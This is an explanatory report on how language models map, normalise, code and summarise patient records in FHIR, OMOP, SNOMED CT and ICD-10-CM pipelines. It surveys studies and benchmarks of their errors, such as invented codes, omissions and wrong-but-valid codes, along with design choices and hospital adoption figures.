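# Risks of Language Models in Health Data Integration and Record Transformation

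## What do language models do to patient records behind the scenes?

Health data integration is the work of moving patient records between computer systems that store them in different ways. A hospital keeps each patient's history, test results, medicines and letters in an electronic health record (EHR). *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024*, from the US government's health IT office (ONC), describes EHRs as ubiquitous in the country's acute care hospitals. The information rarely stays there. An insurer needs billing codes, the next hospital needs the diagnoses and medicines, researchers want a table they can query, and the family doctor expects a letter. Each of these recipients is a downstream system, meaning any system or person that receives a record after it has been transformed. A pipeline is the chain of software steps that extracts, changes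 and delivers the record.

For decades, people and fixed conversion rules did the transforming. Hospitals and software vendors are now adding large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and generate new text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. In a pipeline they do four jobs:

- **Mapping** matches a field or term in one system to its equivalent in another.
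- **Normalisation** replaces varied wordings, units or local names with one standard concept.
- **Clinical coding** assigns standard codes to the diagnoses and procedures in a patient's notes.
- **Summarising** condenses many notes into a short text for the next reader.

### One hospital stay, four versions of the record

In an invented example, a 61-year-old woman spends four days in a US hospital with pneumonia. Her blood tests show high glucose, and a doctor types into the notes, "New dx T2DM 4 Apr 2025, start metformin." A clinician immediately understands this as a new diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and a drug to treat it, but to a billing program it is only a string of characters.

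The hospital refers her to a diabetes clinic and sends the record ahead as a message in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard data format for exchanging health records. FHIR breaks records into typed units called resources, such as Condition for a diagnosis and MedicationStatement for a medicine. The diagnosis also needs a code that the clinic's system recognises, often from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary that gives each concept a numeric identifier. SNOMED International (2025), which maintains the vocabulary, publishes tables of concepts, their descriptions and the relationships between them, along with maps to the ICD diagnosis codes. The vocabulary keeps changing, and the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) lists a new international edition dated 30 October 2026.

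Turning "T2DM" into a SNOMED CT number is normalisation, and choosing the resource and field where it belongs is mapping. HL7 Europe, a branch of the organisation behind FHIR, publishes a sample discharge report with an entry for type 2 diabetes. The doctor's sentence would produce much the same entry:

| Field | Value | Basis in the doctor's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Resource type | Condition | "dx", for diagnosis |
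| Clinical status | Active | Inferred from a new diagnosis with treatment starting |
| Code | SNOMED CT 44054006; ICD-10 E11 | "T2DM" |
| Onset | 2025-04-04 | "4 Apr 2025", which is the date of diagnosis |
| Subject | Link to the patient's own entry | None; it comes from the record that holds the sentence |

The onset line is easy to get wrong. Type 2 diabetes usually develops over years, and the doctor wrote down only when the hospital found it. FHIR has a separate field for the date someone recorded a condition, but a careless conversion puts the date under onset anyway. The clinic then receives a record that gives 4 April as the date the diabetes began.

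The bill needs a different code set, ICD-10-CM, which contains the US billable diagnosis codes that payers and statisticians both use. HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM* (2026) lists 74,879 billable codes from October 2026. The set changes every year, and ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* lists 190 additions and 30 deletions in the latest update, including new codes that separate plantar fasciitis of the right foot from that of the left. The patient's diabetes becomes E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications, which appears in a sample entry in HL7's *Da Vinci Risk Adjustment Implementation Guide*. The international code E11 names only the disease, but the digit after the point in the American code also covers complications, so whoever assigns it has to check the rest of the notes for kidney or eye disease.

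Fixed software handles the next steps. According to CMS's *ERRATA*, Medicare's "grouper" program assigns each case to a payment group based on its diagnosis and procedure codes and the patient's age, sex and discharge status. A companion program checks the claim's codes for errors.

Months later, the stay may turn up in a research database. OMOP is a common database layout that lets researchers run the same query on records from many hospitals. Reich and Ostropolets point out in *Standardized Vocabularies* that without such a layout, each researcher faces a great many ways to describe the same clinical event. An OMOP row for a diagnosis can hold both the original code and the standard concept. In the nausea example from Vanderbilt's copy of the OMOP conventions, a row may hold concept 45431665, the term from an older British code set called Read, alongside the standard concept, 31967.

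Researchers then work almost entirely from the standard column. Emory's *Condition Occurrence* guide instructs them to use it instead of the raw codes for any analysis across sites. If the conversion was wrong, they can still compare it with the original code, unless the hospital leaves that column empty. UCLH, a London hospital group, labels the columns for source wording and source code "Not used" in its *Condition Occurrence* layout. Without them, the row lacks part of its provenance, the record of where an entry came from and what person or software produced or changed it.

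Finally, the family doctor gets a discharge letter that condenses four days of notes, charts and results into about a page. No code list constrains this step, and most of the skill lies in choosing what to leave out. A letter that covered the pneumonia thoroughly but omitted the new diabetes would still read well.

### Fixed rules and language models

A fixed conversion rule, for example, writes 44054006 whenever the local diagnosis field contains "DM2". The same input always gives the same output. If a new doctor starts typing "T2D", the rule finds no match, and the record goes to an error list or arrives with a blank field that somebody can count.

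Rules have defects too. A wrong rule repeats its mistake on every record until someone corrects it. Standard vocabularies also lack some of the detail in the original records, so converting to them can lose information. *Redefining Health Care Data Interoperability* (Yoon, 2024) tested for that loss by using a published mapping table to convert hospital diagnoses from ICD-9-CM, the predecessor of ICD-10-CM, into SNOMED CT and back. It compared this with ChatGPT 3.5, which turned each code into a short phrase and the phrase back into a code. The model preserved the original codes more consistently, particularly for common diagnoses. ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, but its advantage is general, since a language model can process wording that a mapping table doesn't include.

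The same flexibility makes a model's failures harder to notice. When the output format has a field for a value that the source lacks, the model can fill in a likely one that looks like the correct values around it. Its output can also vary from run to run. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words, and engineers turn it down for this kind of work. Yoon set it to 0. In *Summarizing FHIR® to OMOP Transformation Exceptions using Generative AI*, Sweeney, Kimura and Li used 0.2 when their model wrote database queries and 0.6 for conceptual questions. A low temperature makes repeat runs more alike but does not ensure that the output is correct, and two differently worded notes about the same illness may still get different codes.

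When Sweeney and colleagues' model invented a database column that did not exist, the query threw an error and returned nothing, so the mistake was easy to notice. An invented diagnosis in a correctly formatted FHIR entry triggers no such error.

### Writing the rules once, or transforming every record

How much this matters depends on where in the pipeline the model is used. One option is to use it at design time, when the model proposes conversion rules, people inspect and correct them, and ordinary software then applies them to the records. Marfoglia, Robustelli and colleagues took roughly this approach in *A LLMOps-Driven Framework for Clinical Data Harmonization*, using a public dataset on patients with artificial legs. Their model suggested a FHIR resource for each source term, such as DeviceDefinition for the commercial name of a prosthetic knee. About 60% of its suggestions were appropriate.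 That rate would be far too low for software running unattended, but experts still had to review the mapping, and suggestions they reject are not applied to patients' records.

The other option is to run the model on every record, as Yoon did. If a hospital has 20,000 stays a year and ten codes per stay, the model makes 200,000 coding decisions annually, and each is a separate output that could be wrong in a different way. A model used only at design time, on a source database with 200 columns, produces 200 proposals, which a few people can check in days. A bad rule that slips past review damages every matching record, but correcting the rule once and rerunning it repairs them all.

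Mapping can happen at design time, and so can much of normalisation, because a hospital can list its distinct local terms and have people approve a translation for each. Coding from free text and summarising have to run record by record, because there is no finite list of notes to approve in advance.

Sweeney and colleagues, who work for or with the software vendor InterSystems, use a model more cautiously. Fixed software converts the FHIR records to OMOP, and the model only explains the resulting errors and warnings. On the one support ticket they describe, its diagnosis was close to the one staff had already reached by hand. They say such problems used to take days or weeks of messages back and forth, and now take minutes.

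### Why organisations adopt the models

Language models are used to convert records mostly to save labour. Marfoglia and colleagues estimate that their conversion takes about 360 hours of expert time by hand, including about 250 hours for choosing FHIR resources and defining templates. With the model's help, they estimate 149 hours, a saving of 59%. They based these figures on the timeline of an earlier project and on expert feedback, not on a timed side-by-side comparison. Checking that the output conforms to the agreed FHIR profiles accounts for about 40 hours in both estimates, because that step was outside the tool's scope.

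Accuracy is the second motive, but the evidence for it is weaker. Manual mapping is error-prone, as Marfoglia and colleagues note. However, they compared only the hours that manual and assisted mapping took, so their figures don't show which was more accurate.

Coding is also under financial pressure, because codes determine what a hospital earns and vendors market their products on speed. *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that AKASA's product handles inpatient coding in under 90 seconds. *XpertDox Raises $20M to Scale Neuro-Symbolic AI Medical Coding* (Pennic, 2026) reports that XpertDox advertises more than 91% "touchless" coding. Both figures come from the vendors. The touchless rate measures how often people stay out of the process, so a system could score well on it while assigning bad codes.

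### Pilots and routine use

The most reliable adoption figures come from a national survey of US hospitals in 2025, which Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed for 2,203 hospitals. They found that 77% used generative AI, the family of systems that includes language models. The most common use, at 73%, was turning recorded consultations into notes. Several of the other uses fall within the four jobs:

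| Use of generative AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Generating or suggesting billing codes from the chart | 45% |
| Generating discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Summarising the chart for nursing handoff | 33% |
| Summarising the chart when a patient moves between care settings | 26% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2024, counting only tools built into the EHR. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, so use roughly doubled in a year.

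The survey counts a hospital as a user whether it runs a tool on one ward or on every discharge. Its billing category combines software that suggests codes to a human coder with software that assigns them, though the two are very different for safety purposes. The survey did not list mapping or normalisation as uses, so it gives no national figure for the two jobs that patients and clinicians are least likely to notice.

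Surveys of finance chiefs show that health systems' interest in generative AI for billing far exceeds their use of it. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, cites one in which 80% of health systems were exploring, piloting or implementing it for billing in 2025. In a more recent survey, 37% were using it for that purpose. Product launches are weaker evidence of use because they show little more than that a feature is available to hospitals. For example, *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Oracle Health, a large EHR vendor, added automated coding of professional fees and AI chart review to its US product in August 2026.

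Outside the US, the documented cases are smaller. In August 2025, the British government announced a pilot at Chelsea and Westminster, an NHS trust in London. Digital Health's *AI-assisted tool on FDP will help write hospital discharge letters* (2025) reports that a language model there extracts diagnoses and test results from the record to help draft discharge documents, which a medical expert then reviews.

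One platform in South Australia is partly in routine use and partly on trial. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* (Malycha, White and colleagues, 2026) describes software that has served two intensive care units since 2022 and automatically sends 115 variables per admission to a national registry, work that staff previously did by hand. The platform's coding tool, which does use a language model, was still in validation in September 2026. Registry nurses came to depend on the intensive care displays while the system was still officially a research project, so managers had to adjust its governance in 2025.

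### Three kinds of error, and how researchers score them

Fabrication, which many writers call hallucination, is output that the source does not support. If a generated discharge letter gives a metformin dose of 500 mg twice a day but the patient's notes contain no dose, the dose is a fabrication even if it is the usual one. An omission is a relevant fact in the source that is missing from the output, as when the letter leaves out the patient's diabetes.

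A wrong-but-valid code is one that exists and passes format checks but does not match the source record. For example, if a patient's code is E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications), then E10.9 (type 1 diabetes without complications) is wrong but differs by only one digit. A program that checks only whether a code exists will accept either.

To put a number on coding errors, researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the model found. If a stay should have ten codes and a model produces eight, six of them correct, precision is 6/8 or 0.75 and recall is 6/10 or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

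F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.9 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The result runs from 0 to 1, and papers often multiply it by 100. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a model cannot score high by producing a few safe codes and skipping the rest.

The score depends heavily on which records go into the test. Malycha and colleagues tested the South Australian tool on 50,000 hospital episodes and got an F1 of 71%. All but one of the researchers hold shares in the company behind the tool. Many of the episodes were routine kidney dialysis, which is repetitive and which software already coded automatically; in dialysis units the tool scored above 99%. Without the dialysis episodes, the F1 fell to 57.86%. It ranged from 24% to 47% in psychiatric care and among patients with several complex illnesses.

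## What goes wrong when a model converts records between formats and vocabularies?

Converting a clinical note to FHIR takes five steps: extract a fact from the text, choose a resource type, fill in its fields, attach a standard code and validate the result. Older pipelines ran a separate program for each step. A language model can do the first four in one pass, which saves a lot of engineering but often leaves no intermediate output to inspect when an entry is wrong.

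Suppose the notes on the woman with pneumonia also contain the line "No vomiting. Mother breast ca at 52. Glucose 219."

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the fact | Vomiting is absent | Vomiting becomes a symptom |
| Choose the resource | FamilyMemberHistory for the cancer | Condition, which makes the cancer the patient's own |
| Fill the fields | 219 mg/dL | 219 mmol/L, about 18 times too high |
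| Attach the code | The SNOMED CT code for a blood glucose test | A number that does not exist, or the code for another test |
| Validate | The software rejects a faulty entry | The entry passes because its format is correct |

### Finding the facts and choosing the resource

Clinical notes often mention findings that the patient does not have. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested how well language models attach SNOMED CT codes to discharge summaries. The rules for their answer key allow "vomiting" in "no vomiting" to be linked to the concept for vomiting. That is harmless in a vocabulary test, because the link records only what the word means. But a pipeline that turned every such link into a FHIR Condition would record symptoms that doctors had ruled out. The model can mark a Condition as "refuted",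 but a downstream program that reads only the codes will still count a case of vomiting.

A model can also misfile a relative's illness. FHIR puts family illnesses in FamilyMemberHistory, while a Condition belongs to the patient named in its subject field. If the model enters a mother's cancer as a Condition in her daughter's record, the record wrongly shows that the daughter had cancer, with a valid code and a plausible age of onset. Studies of free-text conversion mostly score by type of entry, such as diagnoses or medicines, so they don't report how often this mistake occurs.

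Apart from such cases, choosing the resource type is much easier than writing the entry. In *Using a Diverse Test Suite to Assess Large Language Models*, Idrissi-Yaghir, Arzideh and colleagues (2025) removed the type label from 1,000 existing FHIR entries, and GPT-4o named the missing type almost every time (F1 0.999). When models had to write the entries from 150 synthetic notes, the best one, a preview of GPT-4.5, scored 0.36. That test was unusually harsh, because GPT-4o had written the notes from the FHIR entries and no model could recover a detail that GPT-4o had left out. The models are also more than a year old.

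### Dates, units and links

Models can put dates in the wrong field partly because FHIR has several fields for them. A procedure can have a single date, or a period with a start and an end. *Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models* (Ozonze, Okonor and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on matching research database fields to FHIR fields, and one recurring error was to put a procedure's date at the end of a period. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data* (Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa, 2026) gives a similar example from intensive care. The time a patient enters the unit belongs at the start of the stay, and a model that picked the end field would record it as the time the patient left.

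When a source record omits units, a model filling a unit field has to supply them and may choose the wrong ones. One line in Born and colleagues' data gives glucose as 219, urea nitrogen as 19 and creatinine as 0.9, all without units. An American clinician would read the glucose as mg/dL, but many countries report it in mmol/L. Restricting the model to a list of permitted units doesn't help much, because the wrong unit can also be on the list. Any such list for medicines would include both milligrams and micrograms, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

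FHIR entries also refer to one another. A MedicationStatement refers to the patient and can refer to the Condition the drug treats, so a model that extracts the metformin correctly can still link it to the pneumonia. In Ozonze and colleagues' test, the ID of the clinician who performed a procedure sometimes ended up in the field for the procedure's own ID.

Counts of wrong links in converted notes are scarce. In *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins*, Brens, Meng and colleagues (2026) report 42 errors in 20 notes, including 17 missed facts, 12 codes at the wrong level of detail and eight wrong links. This is weak evidence because they checked the notes themselves and, in their captions, describe the headline accuracy results as placeholders until the experiments are done. Their design, which shows the model candidate codes and restricts its output to the FHIR format,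 still needs a proper test.

Validation catches formatting errors. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, had three small open models turn 320 invented case descriptions into structured entries, and a fixed program checked the format of each one. The program accepted 89% of the entries at first, and 99% after the models had up to three chances to correct them using its error messages. Nearly all the failures were differences in convention, such as writing BD where the format required BID (both mean twice daily). Shen did not check whether the codes existed or suited the patient.

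The repair loop could also add errors. Shen's format included two fields recording whether someone had checked for allergies and drug interactions, and it accepted only "true" in both. The program treated "false" as a format error and sent it back for correction, even when no one had done the check.

### Accuracy on whole documents

Frei, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) note in *Infherno* that FHIR-GPT, an early system from 2023, produced only MedicationStatement entries and that its output sometimes failed to parse. Their own system handles several resource types. It lets a model search SNOMED CT, write code that builds the FHIR entries and correct the code when it throws an error.

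Researchers tested six models on ten anonymised English records and compared the medicines in the output with a list that people had made. None invented a medicine, but all missed many. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best, found about 60%, and GPT-5 found about 40%. Many of the missed drugs appeared outside the discharge medication list, where it was unclear whether the patient still took them. When the researchers excluded the entries that every model had missed, Gemini's share rose to 94%.

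They also compared Gemini's entries with their own manual ones on ten short German letters written by ChatGPT. Gemini missed six main facts that the human annotators had recorded, and the annotators missed thirteen that Gemini found. Where the two versions differed in quality, Gemini's was better nearly twice as often. The letters were an easy test, but the annotators' omissions show that manual conversion isn't a perfect standard.

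The most informative results on real letters come from University Hospital Essen in Germany. In *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter medical model on synthetic discharge letters that another model had written from the hospital's FHIR data. Three dermatologists and a medical student reviewed the trained model's output on 30 real letters. An entry counted as correct only if every field was right, so a medicine with the wrong dose was an error.

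| Type of entry | Specially trained model | General model (Qwen3-235B) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | 97.9% | 96.9% |
| Medicines | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| Tumour details | 86.1% | 56.5% |
| Main diagnosis, broad category only | 78.9% | 75.8% |
| Procedures | 61.3% | 43.5% |

Laboratory values and medicines usually appear in the letter as names and numbers that the model can copy. But a procedure code combines body site, side, technique and route of access, which may be spread across several paragraphs of the letter.

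The trained model had an average error rate of 12.5%. Two of the dermatologists independently reviewed six letters and disagreed on 12.3% of their judgements, so part of the model's error rate may reflect cases where doctors differ over the right answer. However, the percentages seem to cover only what each model extracted. For example, one model extracted 79 tumour entries and the other 223. The trained model tended to leave fields out when it was unsure, and the facts it skipped would not count as errors.

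### How a SNOMED CT identifier works

The code for type 2 diabetes, 44054006, looks arbitrary but has an internal structure.

| Part | In 44054006 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Item identifier | 44054 | Distinguishes this concept from every other |
| Namespace | None | Seven digits that identify the organisation behind a local extension; core identifiers have none |
| Partition | 00 | Shows whether the number belongs to a concept, a description or a relationship, and whether it has a namespace |
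| Check digit | 6 | Guards against typing errors; a formula computes it from all the other digits |

If someone mistypes one digit, the formula gives a different result and software can reject the number. But the check digit shows only that the number is well formed. The code for type 1 diabetes, 46635009, passes the same test, so it would be valid but wrong for this patient.

The digits of a SNOMED CT identifier do not describe the disease. Nothing in 44054006 (type 2 diabetes) and 46635009 (type 1 diabetes) shows that the two conditions are related. A model therefore cannot work out a code from its meaning and has to have memorised it, and SNOMED CT has hundreds of thousands of codes. Older coding software picks from a fixed list, so it can choose the wrong code but cannot invent one. A language model writes the number a few digits at a time. This often reproduces the real code for a common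 concept, but for other concepts it produces digits that look like a SNOMED CT identifier and end in a check digit the model has guessed.

### How often models invent codes

Born and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their material was 272 discharge summaries from a US hospital database. They reserved 204 for training other systems and tested on the remaining 68, which contain about 24,000 terms with a SNOMED CT code in the answer key. Each model worked in four settings:

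| Setting | The model's task | Codes that do not exist | Match with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | Find each term, give its exact character position and write its code | 12–19% | F1 of 2–16% |
| Mention | Find each term and write its code | 11–18% | F1 of 44–61% |
| Given span | Write the code for terms already marked in the text | 14–19% | 30–45% correct |
| Retrieval | Find each term, then choose from five codes that a search returned | Almost none | F1 of 19–23% |

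The end-to-end scores are low partly because language models are bad at counting characters. The mention setting is closer to what a hospital would do. In all three settings without retrieval, between about 11% and 20% of the codes did not exist. Counting each distinct code only once raises the share to between 19% and 55%.

Results were worst for short laboratory abbreviations such as MCH and RDW, two routine red blood cell measurements, even though valid codes existed for them. For MCV, another red cell measurement, GPT-5.2 sometimes did not follow its instructions and wrote a code from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. One of these was the correct LOINC code for MCV, and another was the code for the largest dimension of a tumour. Results depended very little on how common a concept was, so restricting a model to familiar diagnoses would not solve the problem.

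Nearly all the nonexistent codes were malformed, usually because of a wrong check digit. In the given-span setting, 34.5% of Claude Opus's distinct codes did not exist and 34.1% broke the format rules. The paper's conclusion puts the malformed share at about a third of the erroneous codes, which doesn't fit these figures. A short program that checks the format can therefore remove most invented codes. It would miss codes that SNOMED CT has retired, which made up about 4% of the distinct codes, and codes from other organisations' extensions. Claude Opus included codes from Britain's National Health Service and the American health company Kaiser Permanente, which are real but which the receiving hospital's software may not recognise.

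When given the text spans to code, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code for about 45 of every 100 terms, a code that does not exist for 14, and a real code that did not match the answer key for 41. A program that checks only whether codes exist would remove the 14, and just over half of the remaining 86 would be right.

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none and each Claude model produced one. But Claude Opus's F1 fell from 61% in the mention setting to 23% with retrieval. The search compared each term with the formal names of SNOMED CT concepts, which a clinician's "MCH" does not much resemble, and returned the five closest. If the right code was not among them, the model could not choose it. Many of the wrong choices were close in meaning, and retrieval beat the other settings on a score that gives credit for closeness. Born and colleagues did not try to tune the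 search, so the drop in F1 mostly reflects this particular search and is weak evidence against retrieval in general.

The authors work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding product, and they used that product to re-annotate the test set. They acknowledge that this favours the product and present its F1 of 90% as an upper bound. The bias does not affect the invented codes in the mention and end-to-end settings, because anyone can check whether a code exists in the March 2025 US release, but it does affect the 41 real codes that were marked wrong. For example, the original answer key linked "Creat" to a creatinine measurement, while the new one requires a serum creatinine measurement, so a model that gives the original code is now marked wrong. The original key had worse errors, though, such as linking "infiltrates" in a description of the lungs to a medical procedure called infiltration.

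The prompt may also have inflated the given-span figures, because it required a numeric code for every term, with no option to decline. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI may do better.

### Matching one database layout to another

When a model maps a whole database at design time, its proposals are wrong often enough to need expert review.

Riquelme-Tornel and colleagues took 65 columns from a US hospital database and asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to find the matching FHIR field for each. With good documentation, a search step always put the right resource among its top two candidates. GPT-4o then found the right field for 81% of the columns, and Llama for 70%. In almost all of its errors, GPT-4o chose the wrong field within the right resource. The scoring was generous, since each model could propose three fields per column and only one had to be correct.

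The researchers then shuffled the columns into a single table and removed the table descriptions, as might happen with a poorly documented old system. GPT-4o's score dropped to between 73% and 77%, and Llama's to between 54% and 58%. These figures relied on column descriptions that a language model had expanded beforehand. With the original descriptions, GPT-4o scored about 11 points lower.

Ozonze and colleagues used ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to map field names from four common research data layouts, including OMOP, to FHIR. They used the models' ordinary web pages in early 2025 and ran each task three times, for 36 runs in all. About 12% of the matches were wrong (314 of 2,583). Laboratory results, vital signs and other observations accounted for 44% of the errors. DeepSeek had the highest average scores, but the differences between the three models were not statistically significant.

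The results also varied between runs. On Sentinel, a US layout for monitoring drug safety, ChatGPT matched 90% of the fields correctly in at least one of three runs but only 23% in all three. Someone who ran the prompt once could not tell which fields it had matched correctly by luck.

*ConStruM* (2026) reports lower accuracy for mapping into OMOP. A system built on GPT-4.1 chose the right target for 95 of 155 fields (61%) in an older version of the same US hospital database, and for 26 of 38 fields (68%) from a generator of synthetic patients. The paper's own method, which supplies more context, added one correct field in the first test and none in the second. Ozonze and colleagues may have found higher accuracy partly because their four layouts are public standards with a published mapping to FHIR, which the chatbots could have seen in training, whereas a hospital's private database has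 no such mapping.

Conversion can lose some meaning because the target vocabulary lacks the right concepts, a problem even a perfect language model would face. In *Bridging openEHR and OMOP*, Kohler, Boscá and colleagues (2026) had experts write fixed rules to convert 198 templates from openEHR, another record standard, into OMOP. OMOP had no standard concept for 8.6% of the main concept fields, and its concepts for some others were too coarse. For example, doctors divide class III heart failure into IIIa and IIIb, but the conversion merges the two because the target vocabulary has only class III.

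### Letting the model propose and a table supply the code

In a safer design, the model reads the note and proposes a term, such as "type 2 diabetes mellitus", but doesn't write the code. Ordinary software then searches a current copy of the vocabulary and copies the code from the matching row. If nothing matches well enough, the software leaves the field empty or sends the term to a person.

*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) used this approach to build a set of artificial patient records. A language model extracted diagnoses and findings from medical exam questions and could suggest candidate codes, but fixed rules matched each concept to ICD-10-CM, SNOMED CT or LOINC. For a question about a patient with confusion, great thirst and frequent urination, the pipeline assigned E11.01, the code for a severe complication of type 2 diabetes. The paper shows how to build such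 a pipeline but doesn't measure its performance on a hospital's own notes.

*Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much search and language models each contribute to matching 437 Brazilian Portuguese search terms to a primary care code set with about 1,300 categories. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.43 without search results. Taking the first search result every time, with no language model, scored 0.80. Of 33 models that chose from the search results, 28 beat this baseline, and the best reached 0.87. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o alone therefore came from the search.

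Eryılmaz and colleagues' search did much better than Born and colleagues', probably because it had far fewer codes to tell apart and a richer index. The index held 73,563 labels, including everyday phrases and acronyms, while Born and colleagues' contained only formal names. The Essen researchers also had success with a richer index, which included their hospital's own descriptions. A second model chose from the ten closest codes, and the F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.87 for full diagnosis codes and from 0.63 to 0.73 for procedure codes. When no candidate was a close match, Eryılmaz and colleagues kept the original model's code, which avoids some bad replacements but lets an invented code through.

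It matters that software, rather than the model, copies codes into the record. In Frei and colleagues' system, the model could search SNOMED CT but then wrote the entry itself. On the ten real records, GPT-5 attached 63 codes to medicines, and only 42 were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 104 of its codes right with the same tool.

Several kinds of error remain when software looks up the code. The primary care set has four codes for "chest pain", depending on whether the pain comes from the heart, the muscles, the lungs or an unknown source, and the term alone doesn't show which applies. An outdated copy of the vocabulary will supply retired codes. The lookup also can't correct a wrong term from the model. If the model reads "no vomiting" and proposes "vomiting", the software will find the correct code for vomiting and add it to the record of a patient who wasn't vomiting.

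## How accurate is automated diagnosis coding?

Before looking up the code for each term, a clinical coder reads the discharge summary and the notes behind it and decides which conditions to include. Under US rules, coders include a condition only if it affected the patient's care during that stay, so they leave out an old illness that nobody treated or checked. They also leave out symptoms that a confirmed diagnosis already explains, so a patient with pneumonia doesn't also get a code for her cough.

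The coder then picks the most specific code that the notes support. "Type 2 diabetes" alone becomes E11.9, but if the notes also describe diabetic kidney disease, the combination code E11.22 covers both. The rules forbid both guessing details that the doctor didn't write down and ignoring details that are there. The rule for uncertain diagnoses depends on the setting. If a hospital discharges an inpatient with "probable pneumonia", the coder treats the pneumonia as confirmed, but after an outpatient visit the same words don't justify the code.

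Some codes also require the coder to add others. Instructions in the official code book, such as "code first" and "use additional code", determine which codes go together and in what order. For example, E11.22 requires another code for the stage of the kidney disease.

### One broken wrist, six codes

Suppose the woman from the earlier example slips on a wet floor while cooking and goes to an emergency department. The doctor writes, "Closed Colles fx R wrist, slipped in kitchen of her house while cooking. T2DM on metformin, glucose checked before sedation." A complete set of codes looks like this:

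| Code | Meaning | Why it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| S52.531A | Colles' fracture of the right radius, closed, active treatment | The injury itself, with its type and side |
| W01.0XXA | Fall on the same level from slipping or tripping | An injury calls for a cause; the two Xs fill empty positions so that the A comes seventh |
| Y92.010 | Kitchen of a single-family house | Place where it happened |
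| Y93.G3 | Cooking and baking | What she was doing, if the notes mention it |
| E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes without complications | Staff checked her glucose because of it |
| Z79.84 | Long-term use of oral diabetes drugs | The code book's entry for E11 asks for it |

The cause code must end in the same letter as the fracture code, and both letters change to D when she returns for a routine check of the healing bone. The doctor's sentence doesn't mention a place code, so the coder has to know to add one for an injury. US guidelines encourage cause and place codes but leave it to states and payers to require them. Two careful coders could therefore produce lists of different lengths from this note.

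### From recalling codes to reading records

*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early test of language models as coders, used code descriptions instead of patient records. The researchers gave models the official descriptions of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had recorded over a year, and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4 did best, producing the exact code 33.9% of the time, while Llama 2, an open model, did so 1.5% of the time. The researchers concluded that language models were not fit for medical coding without further research.

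That conclusion was fair for the models of 2023, but the study tested only whether they could recall codes from memory, which a model doesn't need to do when the pipeline looks codes up in a table. Most of the codes were also rare, with a median of nine uses a year. In a sample of 200 weighted towards common codes, two physicians rated 78% of GPT-4's answers as exact or equivalent in meaning.

Matching a single diagnosis phrase to a code is now fairly reliable. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026), a small trained model proposed ten candidate codes for each short phrase, and a language model helped with about a third of the phrases. The system chose the right code 83% of the time. However, it only had to find the parent code, which is broader than the billable codes under it, and someone had already picked the diagnosis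 out of the record.

Coding a whole hospital stay is much harder. The broadest current comparison is Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026), a benchmark of 2,755 de-identified US patient records. Each record contains a discharge summary with supporting progress and consultation notes. Two certified coders coded each record independently, without AI, and then resolved their differences together. The records are private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

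On 19 November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63.57%. Newer models did not always do better:

| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.57% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59.06% | Gemini 4 Argon | 58.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.07% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.51% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52.73% | GPT-6 Astra | 48.49% |

Vals AI gives no reason for the declines. A drop of almost 14 points across 2,755 records is too large to be due to chance, even though the test settings allow some variation between runs. The cause may be that coding depends on exhaustive listing and familiarity with coders' habits, and a model can improve at reasoning without improving at either. Whatever the cause, a hospital that upgrades its model can't assume its coding will improve.

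Most errors were diagnoses the models missed altogether. The models rarely confused the main diagnosis with a secondary one, and they did better on main diagnoses than on the rest. They handled type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and acute kidney failure well but struggled with depression. They did worst on the chapters for mental disorders and "Z" codes, which cover circumstances such as a family history of cancer or long-term use of a drug. Even the best models scored poorly when only the first three characters, which name the broad category, had to match, because this doesn't make up for diagnoses they never listed.

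Vals AI's breakdown classifies each expected code as correct, mismatched or missing. It has no category for unsupported codes that a model adds, so the benchmark provides less information about surplus diagnoses than about missing ones.

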